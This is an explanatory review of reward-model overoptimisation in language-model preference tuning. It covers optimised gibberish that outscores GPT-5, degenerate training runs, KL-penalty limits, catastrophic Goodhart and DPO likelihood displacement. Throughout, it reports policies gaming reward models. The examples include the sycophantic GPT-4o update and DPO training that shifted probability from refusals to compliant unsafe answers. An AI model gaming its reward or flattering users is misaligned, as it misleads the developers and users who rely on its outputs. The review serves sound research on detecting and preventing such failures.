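In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for nonsense that reward models score highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick the better response to a prompt.

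In one experiment, researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the only signal and no KL penalty. A fixed substitution replaced the tokens in each response before the reward model read it, so text that was fluent when the policy wrote it reached the reward model as a jumble. The search for high-scoring text therefore took place outside natural language from the start. One version of the substitution used the mismatch between the vocabularies of two model families, and the other shuffled a single vocabulary at random.

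For the test, the trained policies produced eight responses to each of 100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of these responses with the scores of GPT-5's answers and of randomly drawn tokens. They also repeated the experiment on a sister model built on Qwen instead of Llama.

| Text | Llama reward model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen reward model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 |
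|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The shares come from comparing each response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero does not affect them. But the two reward models' scores are on different scales, so GPT-5's lower average with the Qwen model does not mean that this model rates GPT-5's answers as worse than the other model does.

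One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The optimised response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among punctuation and fragments of several languages. The Llama reward model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this 13.12-point gap corresponds to odds of about 500,000 to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish.

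Both reward models gave random tokens low scores, so they do not reward all unfamiliar text. Shuffling the vocabulary was not enough to produce high scores either. Before training, responses passed through the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 with the Llama reward model, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5. Reinforcement learning raised the scores by gradually shifting the policy towards token patterns that scored higher.

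Random strings show how a reward model scores typical nonsense, whereas optimisation searches for the highest score. There are so many possible strings that a reward model can be right about almost all nonsense and still be badly wrong about an enormous number of strings. A developer who sees low scores on scrambled sentences has therefore learned little about what a policy might find during training.

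The high scores also depended on length, at least for the mismatched vocabularies and the Llama model. Zhang and colleagues truncated these responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each truncated version. The shortest versions had negative scores on average, and the mean score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to above 30. The reward model was evidently not adding up points for particular words. Training scored only whole responses, of up to 2,048 tokens, so it did not favor strings whose beginnings also scored well.

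### Would ordinary tuning find such strings?

Zhang and colleagues proved that gibberish with very high scores exists and that training on scores alone can find it. However, they designed their search to leave natural language, whereas ordinary preference tuning starts with a policy that writes fluent text. The reward model in ordinary tuning also scores the policy's own tokens, without a substitution. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples, so the policy would have to produce a string of programming terms and foreign fragments before training could make that string more likely.

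The KL penalty usually discourages gibberish as well, especially in long responses. If the reference model again gives each token of the gibberish a hundredth of the probability it gives each token of a fluent answer, a 2,048-token response would need a reward advantage of about 377 points to overcome the penalty with β at 0.04. The shuffled vocabulary scored only about 26 points higher than GPT-5 on average. With β at 0.001, however, an advantage of about 9 points would be enough, so the gibberish would dominate. The true gap in probability is probably smaller for repetitive strings, because language models readily continue a repetition.

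In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. Its responses were mostly still good, with small quirks such as excessive formatting. Only 1.3% of its responses to test prompts scored above average but were rated very poor by a larger reward model, which stood in for human preferences. The experiment covered one setting with a small policy, but it suggests that overoptimisation does not usually lead straight to gibberish.

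### Training on the failures

To find bad responses, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to write text that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. If two reward models disagree that strongly, at least one is wrong, and the text is probably unlike anything in the comparisons. They then used these responses to repair the target reward model.

The method worked against three leading reward models of the time. Human annotators confirmed that the model had ranked a worse response above a better one in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Skywork gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to text without punctuation. So a search can find incoherent text that scores well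 without abandoning natural language.

The repair was to pair each bad response with an ordinary one labelled as preferred, add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, and train a new reward model from scratch. These pairs supply the missing comparisons, so the loss now lowers the scores of such text. The new model was then attacked again, and after two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

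Policies tuned against the repaired reward models kept improving in quality for two to three times as many steps as those tuned against a conventional one. In the simulated setting, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly. Accuracy on the first RewardBench also hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. The benefit was almost entirely that training could safely continue for longer, which a benchmark of ordinary comparisons would not have shown.

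A remedy that takes less compute is to add comparisons in which the rejected response is a random answer to a different prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found this a strong alternative, though training was less stable than with their own method. These pairs teach the reward model to prefer relevant answers, but because the rejected answers are fluent, they don't directly teach it to penalize broken language.

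Adversarial training has its own limits. If both reward models overrate a text, the search doesn't select it, so it never enters the training data. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the tuned policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar. The whole process also took 672 GPU hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary preference tuning.

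Zhang and colleagues propose it as future work, and whether it would stop the gibberish they found is not yet known. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because the successful strings looked different for each substitution and each reward model. A reward model that has learned to reject one kind may still give high scores to others.

### Averaging over several reward models

An older idea is to score each response with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose errors should ideally differ. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five in 2023, combining the scores by their mean, their median or more cautious rules. The ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members came from separate pretraining runs did best. On Reddit summaries, for example, outputs chosen by ensembles with separate pretraining scored higher than the untuned policy's outputs 90% of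 the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

An ensemble of reward models can correct an error that only one member makes. In one case from the paper, a single reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic answer, and the ensemble lowered the score. But when all members made the same error, the ensemble made it too. In the comparisons for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after tuning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task, while on another they became shorter and left out numbers.

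These outputs were fluent, but Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation also applies to gibberish. The reward models in an ensemble tend to give different scores when a decision is close, and those differences are a useful sign of uncertainty. Far from the training data, the models may all extrapolate in the same direction, and their similar scores then look like confidence.

Bukharin and colleagues found a related weakness in subtracting the members' disagreement from their average score. The disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among a model's ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the responses from their attack (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures, but penalizing it permanently mostly adds noise to training when the policy still writes normally.

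Later work has mainly reduced the computation ensembles need or made them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys methods that share most of one network among the members, average the parameters of several reward models into one, or build a single reward model from specialised parts.

Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks transferred only weakly in cases involving the Skywork model, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Gibberish that gets a high score from one reward model would therefore often get a low score from another, so a second reward model is a useful check when the policy trains against only one. If the policy trains against the whole ensemble, training favours whatever raises the combined score, including any gibberish that all the members score too highly. Such text should be rarer, but Zhang and colleagues attacked only single reward models, so their results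 do not show how much harder it would be to find.

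## What happens when training is pushed too far, and does the KL penalty prevent it?

Several published training runs have ended in broken text, though not always because a reward model overrated it. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summarising model by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, a simple formula that scores how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. Of the versions they compared, this one scored highest on two ROUGE measures, but its summaries were rated the least readable by people who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written each one. Many of its summaries ended in short, cut-off sentences.

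A 2019 training run by Ziegler and colleagues failed even though its text stayed fluent, because the KL penalty preserved the language but could not correct a reward with the wrong sign. A bug had reversed the reward, which they say would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Their brief account makes most sense if the first reversal applied to the whole training signal, r − β · KL, giving −r + β · KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. Reversing the penalty a second time gives −r − β · KL, which favours the worst-rated text that still reads like natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

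*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives an example of a policy that moved much further from its reference model. The policy was trained on a reward model's score, and the post it summarised was by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. At a KL divergence of 9 nats, the summary was a clear question that included the writer's age and city. At 260 nats, it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued with misspelled fragments and swearing. The reward model scored such summaries highly, but human labellers rated them poorly. The 260-nat summary is still recognisably about the post, so the failure is mostly syntactic breakdown.

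Training can also break down without reaching a high reward. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes an attempt to train the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward depended only on how far the response's length was from 20. Less than 1% of the way through the data, the model was answering every prompt with random numbers up to its limit of 256 tokens. This scored very badly, since a response of 256 characters gets −236. But all eight responses in each group now had the same length and therefore the same reward, so none beat the group's average and GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The random numbers were visible in the logged responses, and the curves for the reward and its spread were flat.

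That run used a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Once the rewards were equal, the penalty was the only part of the objective that could still change, and the measured divergence fell to about 0.05 while the reward stayed flat. If the software reported an average per token, as is common, 0.05 over 256 tokens is still about 13 nats per response. Once a string of random numbers had begun, the reference model would also readily continue it, so most of the tokens would add little to the divergence. A low measured divergence therefore doesn't prove that the text has recovered.

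DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) on problems with checkable answers. It avoided learned reward models because it had found that a policy may exploit them in large-scale training. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, but not on the wording of the reasoning in between. The model came to mix languages in its reasoning, which made it hard to read, but the accuracy scores did not reflect this. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. It reported that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

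### Where more optimisation starts to hurt

To find out when a rising reward stops bringing better text, researchers need a second measure that training does not optimise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as this measure, because human ratings throughout training would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised only the proxy score and scored the results with both models.

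They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

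best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient. A larger a makes the initial gain bigger, and a larger b makes the gain fade sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b times d.

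Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The gold score then peaks at d = 4.48, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where it is 1.79 standard deviations above its starting value. By about 148 nats the whole gain has disappeared, and further training makes the policy worse than at the start. With this formula, the gain always disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

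Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference, with the gold score peaking at almost the same divergence for 6 billion parameters as for 1.2 billion. The optimisation method mattered much more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, about ten times as much according to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*. A safe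 KL limit for one method therefore doesn't carry over to another.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses that are unlike the proxy's training data. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then a text that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the gold score, but by half as much.

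The gold score can also fall because answers become false, evasive or too long, so a drop doesn't show that their grammar got worse. If the gold model overrated some kind of gibberish, producing more of it would raise the score.

In one of the paper's examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" By the proxy's scores, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness through which water can damage passing vehicles. It misses the point of the riddle, but its gold score was higher, at 0.55. The sentence is grammatical, as one would expect, because best-of-n can only choose among texts that the untuned policy writes.

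Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train without a separate reward model. They also found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the peak gold score grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, the gold rewards of different responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The possible improvement is then roughly

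σ · √(2 · min(K, log M))

where K is the KL divergence. (This leaves out a factor for how relevant the comparisons are to a given prompt.) Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference model brings no more real improvement, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to guide it.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, and a log M curve explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Under either curve, the peak gold score rises slowly, since √(log M) grows by only about 40% when M grows five-hundredfold. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than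 training a policy, so their results do not cover a policy that starts writing text the reference model would hardly ever produce.

### Can a KL penalty rule out bad text?

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model but doesn't prevent it. Gao and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning runs with different penalties. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but had no measurable effect on the gold score. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference model, much like stopping training early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

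Limiting the distance from the reference model only helps if a policy close to it cannot gain an enormous false reward. Whether it can depends on how often the reference model's responses get extreme scores. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with divergence K can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K), which is about 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats. Aouad and colleagues prove this limit for the gold reward, but the argument applies to any normally distributed score, including a proxy score.

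No such limit exists if the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. (The tail here consists of extreme rewards, not unlikely tokens.) *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

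The policy in their proof behaves like the reference model almost all the time but very rarely writes a response with a very large reward. Suppose the reference model's chance of writing a response that scores above t is 1/t³. For t = 1,000,000, that chance is 10⁻¹⁸. If the policy raises it to one in 100,000, the average reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the reward distribution were not heavy-tailed, and the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising that chance to one in 100,000 would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

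If the true quality of responses is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the reference model despite its huge reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer who read a few hundred responses would probably see only ordinary text, unlike the garbled summaries at 260 nats.

The proof requires that the reward depends only on the finished text and has a finite average under the reference model. It doesn't require the reward model's error to be independent of true quality. The proof shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence would both become very large, and quality might then rise too. A real language model cannot strictly have heavy-tailed rewards,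 because a length limit leaves it with finitely many texts, but the theorem still matters in practice if the rewards look heavy-tailed up to very high values.

Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on the random tokens, which were ambiguous.

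They also used a search algorithm to find strings that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that writing it just 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about these two reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. The much higher-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found doesn't contradict this result, because a high score doesn't show how likely the reference model is to write the text.

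If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as β approaches zero. This result is hard to reconcile with the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the quality of the text.

In the paper's example, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model misjudges only mediocre texts, those with a quality between −1 and 1. Its errors on those texts have a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre text with an error of about 9 than from an excellent text. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore never raises the average quality above 1. (The paper says the average approaches 0, but the calculation gives 1.) Nonsense could cause the same problem if a reward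 model makes its largest errors on strange texts, even when none of its scores are heavy-tailed.

### How the software calculates the penalty

A penalty can also fail because of the way training software calculates it. The exact KL divergence is an average over every possible response, so the software estimates it from the tokens that the policy happens to write. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates. If q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's probability for it, they are

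K1 = −log q

K3 = q − 1 − log q

Both estimates are correct on average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, which is why many developers prefer it. But training uses the gradient of the divergence, not its value, to determine how each parameter should change, and a correct estimate of the divergence can produce a wrong gradient. The gradient depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward, as in PPO, or adds it to the loss, as in GRPO.

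| Estimate | Added to | Average gradient | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of a token-by-token forward KL | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the effects of different samples cancel out on average, so the penalty doesn't restrain the model, however large β is, and only adds noise to training.

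Putting K3 in the reward is worse, because it can push the policy further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1, but the policy has drifted and now gives it only 0.001. If the policy writes this token, it is moving back towards the reference model. K1 is then −4.6, which counts as a bonus, but K3 is 94.4, a heavy penalty, so training makes the token even rarer.

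Using the K3 estimator in the loss avoids this problem, but it penalises the forward KL for each token rather than the reverse KL in the standard objective. The formula for the best policy under a reverse KL penalty therefore does not exactly apply to GRPO.

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to collapse at every value of β. Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward gave better results. With β at 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions. When the policy learned from responses generated by older versions of itself, both options also stabilised some runs that were unstable without a penalty.

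These experiments based the reward on checkable answers and defined collapse as a fall in accuracy. They don't show whether the text became incoherent, but the errors in the gradient would be the same with a learned reward model. Reporting a value for β therefore doesn't fully describe the penalty.

### Other ways to keep text readable

The easiest alternative is to stop training before the text gets worse, which requires a measure other than the reward. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. The team tuned a policy against one model and scored it with both, so that a growing gap between the scores would indicate overoptimisation. But two reward models can make the same mistakes, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with ensembles.

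Human checks can fail too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The standard evaluations had looked good, and users in trials had preferred the update. Expert testers had noticed that the model "felt off", but no evaluation tracked flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after its release. The text was fluent, but early stopping likewise works against incoherence only if someone measures the kind that occurs.

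Another option is to continue training on human text during reinforcement learning. Paulus and colleagues combined the ROUGE reward with next-token prediction on human-written summaries. The combined model had the best readability and relevance ratings of all their versions, and it still scored higher on ROUGE than a model trained with next-token prediction alone. Human summaries end in complete sentences, so the added training discourages the cut-off endings that the ROUGE reward had allowed.

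Ouyang and colleagues' pretraining term works similarly. Unlike the KL penalty, it keeps raising the probability of real human writing. It doesn't directly change the reward model's scores for nonsense, so a large enough false reward could still outweigh it. The evidence from Paulus and colleagues is also limited to summaries by a small model from 2017.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the tuned policy's outputs and train a new reward model on them. If the policy has started to write gibberish, labellers can now reject it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes its procedure as a cycle that can repeat this way.

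Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold score becomes

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the gain over a single round is b·d·log k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, two rounds would raise the gold score at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to about 3.03. They did not test this. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, and it must break down for large k, since the formula fails at very short distances.

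Ziegler and colleagues compared new labels collected during training with labels for only the original model's text. For continuing stories, the two worked about equally well. For summaries of news articles, new labels raised the average ROUGE score by about 3 points, but the researchers warned that this could largely be variation between runs. Collecting labels continuously also made bugs and careless labelling harder to catch. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

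Finally, a developer can reward coherence directly. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined a reward for including important information with one for entailment, meaning that a summary follows logically from a text assumed to be correct. Raters found its summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier model. But all the reinforcement learning runs also included ordinary training on human summaries to protect readability, so the comparison doesn't show how much the entailment reward contributed.

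The blog post about the 20-character summaries suggests, but does not test, a penalty from a strong language model that judges whether a response is coherent. This model could detect many kinds of nonsense, but training could exploit its mistakes too. DeepSeek's language reward is harder to exploit because it only measures the proportion of words in the right language, but incoherent text would still get the full reward if every word were in that language.

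## Can preference tuning without a reward model break language too?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to get the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is meant to produce. The policy generates no text during DPO training, so it cannot find gibberish that a reward model overrates. It can still learn to produce broken text, because the DPO loss compares two given responses and does not directly limit the probabilities of other responses.

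### The loss and the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) has far too many terms to add up, but like any constant that depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The remaining term, β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The DPO loss for one comparison is then

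−log σ(implicit reward of the chosen response − implicit reward of the rejected response)

This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that minimising it changes the policy itself.

Many developers still use a reward model to prepare the comparisons. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used an in-house reward model to score sampled responses and build pairs for writing tasks. It then ran DPO for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on over 100,000 pairs, with β at 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper.

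Suppose β is 0.1 and, before training, the chosen response has a log probability of −50 and the rejected one −55. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0. The table shows two ways training could lower the loss.

| | Log probability, chosen | Log probability, rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −55 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
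| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −40 | −65 | +1 and −1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both fall | −60 | −85 | −1 and −3 | 2 | 0.127 |

In the last row, the chosen response has become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely, yet the loss is the same as in the row above, where that response became 22,000 times more likely. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

Training can also lower the rejected response's log probability without limit, but it can raise the chosen one's by at most 50 nats, because a log probability cannot exceed 0. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly finds that the logarithm gives the rejected response a disproportionate effect on the loss. The two responses also share the network's parameters and often many of their words, so making the rejected response less likely can make the chosen one less likely too.

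### Where the lost probability goes

If some responses become less likely, others must become more likely. In the example, the chosen response had a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²² even before training, so the loss of this one text would hardly matter by itself. But if it has 50 tokens, their average probability (the geometric mean) has dropped from 37% to 30%, and the probability they lost has gone to other tokens at the same positions. Similar good answers use many of the same tokens in similar places, so they have probably become less likely too.

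The comparisons don't determine which texts gain probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates this with three possible responses and two comparisons, in which the first and second responses each beat the other once. The loss is lowest when these two are equally likely relative to the reference model. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

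Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If each response appears in only one comparison and has its own adjustable parameter, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response approaches zero, provided the chosen responses keep some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to texts outside the data. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't rule it out, because a comparison with one certain winner implies an infinite reward gap, which no value of β can offset.

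A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so this proof doesn't show that training ends there. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely output moves probability to the output the model is most confident in. This happens because of how logits are converted to probabilities. In predicting a single token, a training step that lowers one token's log probability lowers its logit and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. The table applies one such step, with a step size of 1, to an invented vocabulary of four tokens.

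| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% | 44% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains eight, mostly at the expense of B and C. If B was the chosen token, it has lost probability although nothing pushed against it directly. Pushing down A, by contrast, spreads probability over the alternatives. (Real DPO also pushes the chosen token up at the same time, which can outweigh the squeezing.)

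Repeated squeezing can produce text that loops. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), squeezing both lowers the probability of the chosen responses and worsens the "repeater phenomenon", in which a model keeps repeating itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found the same squeezing in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell, and the probability of text that was already unlikely fell especially steeply.

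Other recent work limits the finding. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen responses did become more likely, which is the aim of DPO, but so did other outputs that SFT had already made likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already distinguishes from the chosen ones. It concludes that the problem is how strongly training keeps lowering the probability of these responses, not preference tuning itself.

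The original DPO paper gives the clearest example of what happens when nothing restrains that push. DPO multiplies each comparison's update by σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen), a weight that shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. In the example with log probabilities of −50 and −55, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a baseline without the weight, which raised the log probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. When asked to summarise a Reddit post about a woman who hadn't answered her boyfriend's messages, the baseline wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. The researchers attribute this to lowering the probability of rejected responses without constraint.

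This degenerate text came from preference tuning without a reward model, though not from DPO itself. The shrinking weight explains why ordinary DPO runs rarely go wrong so quickly. But the weight never reaches zero, so DPO keeps updating the model for as long as training continues.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the probability of the chosen responses. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

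They showed both kinds in a deliberately simple experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model used one token to say whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token at the start and after its largest drop.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
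|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

A user would hardly notice the change in the first row, despite the alarming number, because the answer is still yes, with different capitalization or a leading space. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to the opposite answer.

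Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that a network uses to turn its internal state into logits. In a one-dimensional example, a single number represents how negative each token is: 1.3 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference, 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. If the state moves by that amount, each logit changes by −0.3 times the token's number, so "Never" changes by −0.39, "No" by −0.3 and "Yes" by +0.3. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

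The same thing happened with whole responses. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers per unsafe request, then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals. During training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Probability moved from the chosen refusals to answers that complied.

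A harmful answer can be fluent, so this failure, though serious, is not a failure of language. The researchers chose refusals because it is easy to tell whether a response has switched between refusing and complying. They say it is difficult to describe which responses become more likely for ordinary long answers. So there is good evidence that displacement can reverse the meaning of a model's answers, but much less evidence about how often it leads to semantic or syntactic breakdown.

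A fall in the chosen responses' probability is often to be expected. Many developers run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, so the reference model roughly imitates them. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the chosen responses is then roughly the negative of the forward KL divergence, and KL divergence is never negative. Almost any movement away from the reference model therefore makes the chosen responses less likely on average. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, summary quality at first improved as this probability fell, and declined only after it had fallen further.

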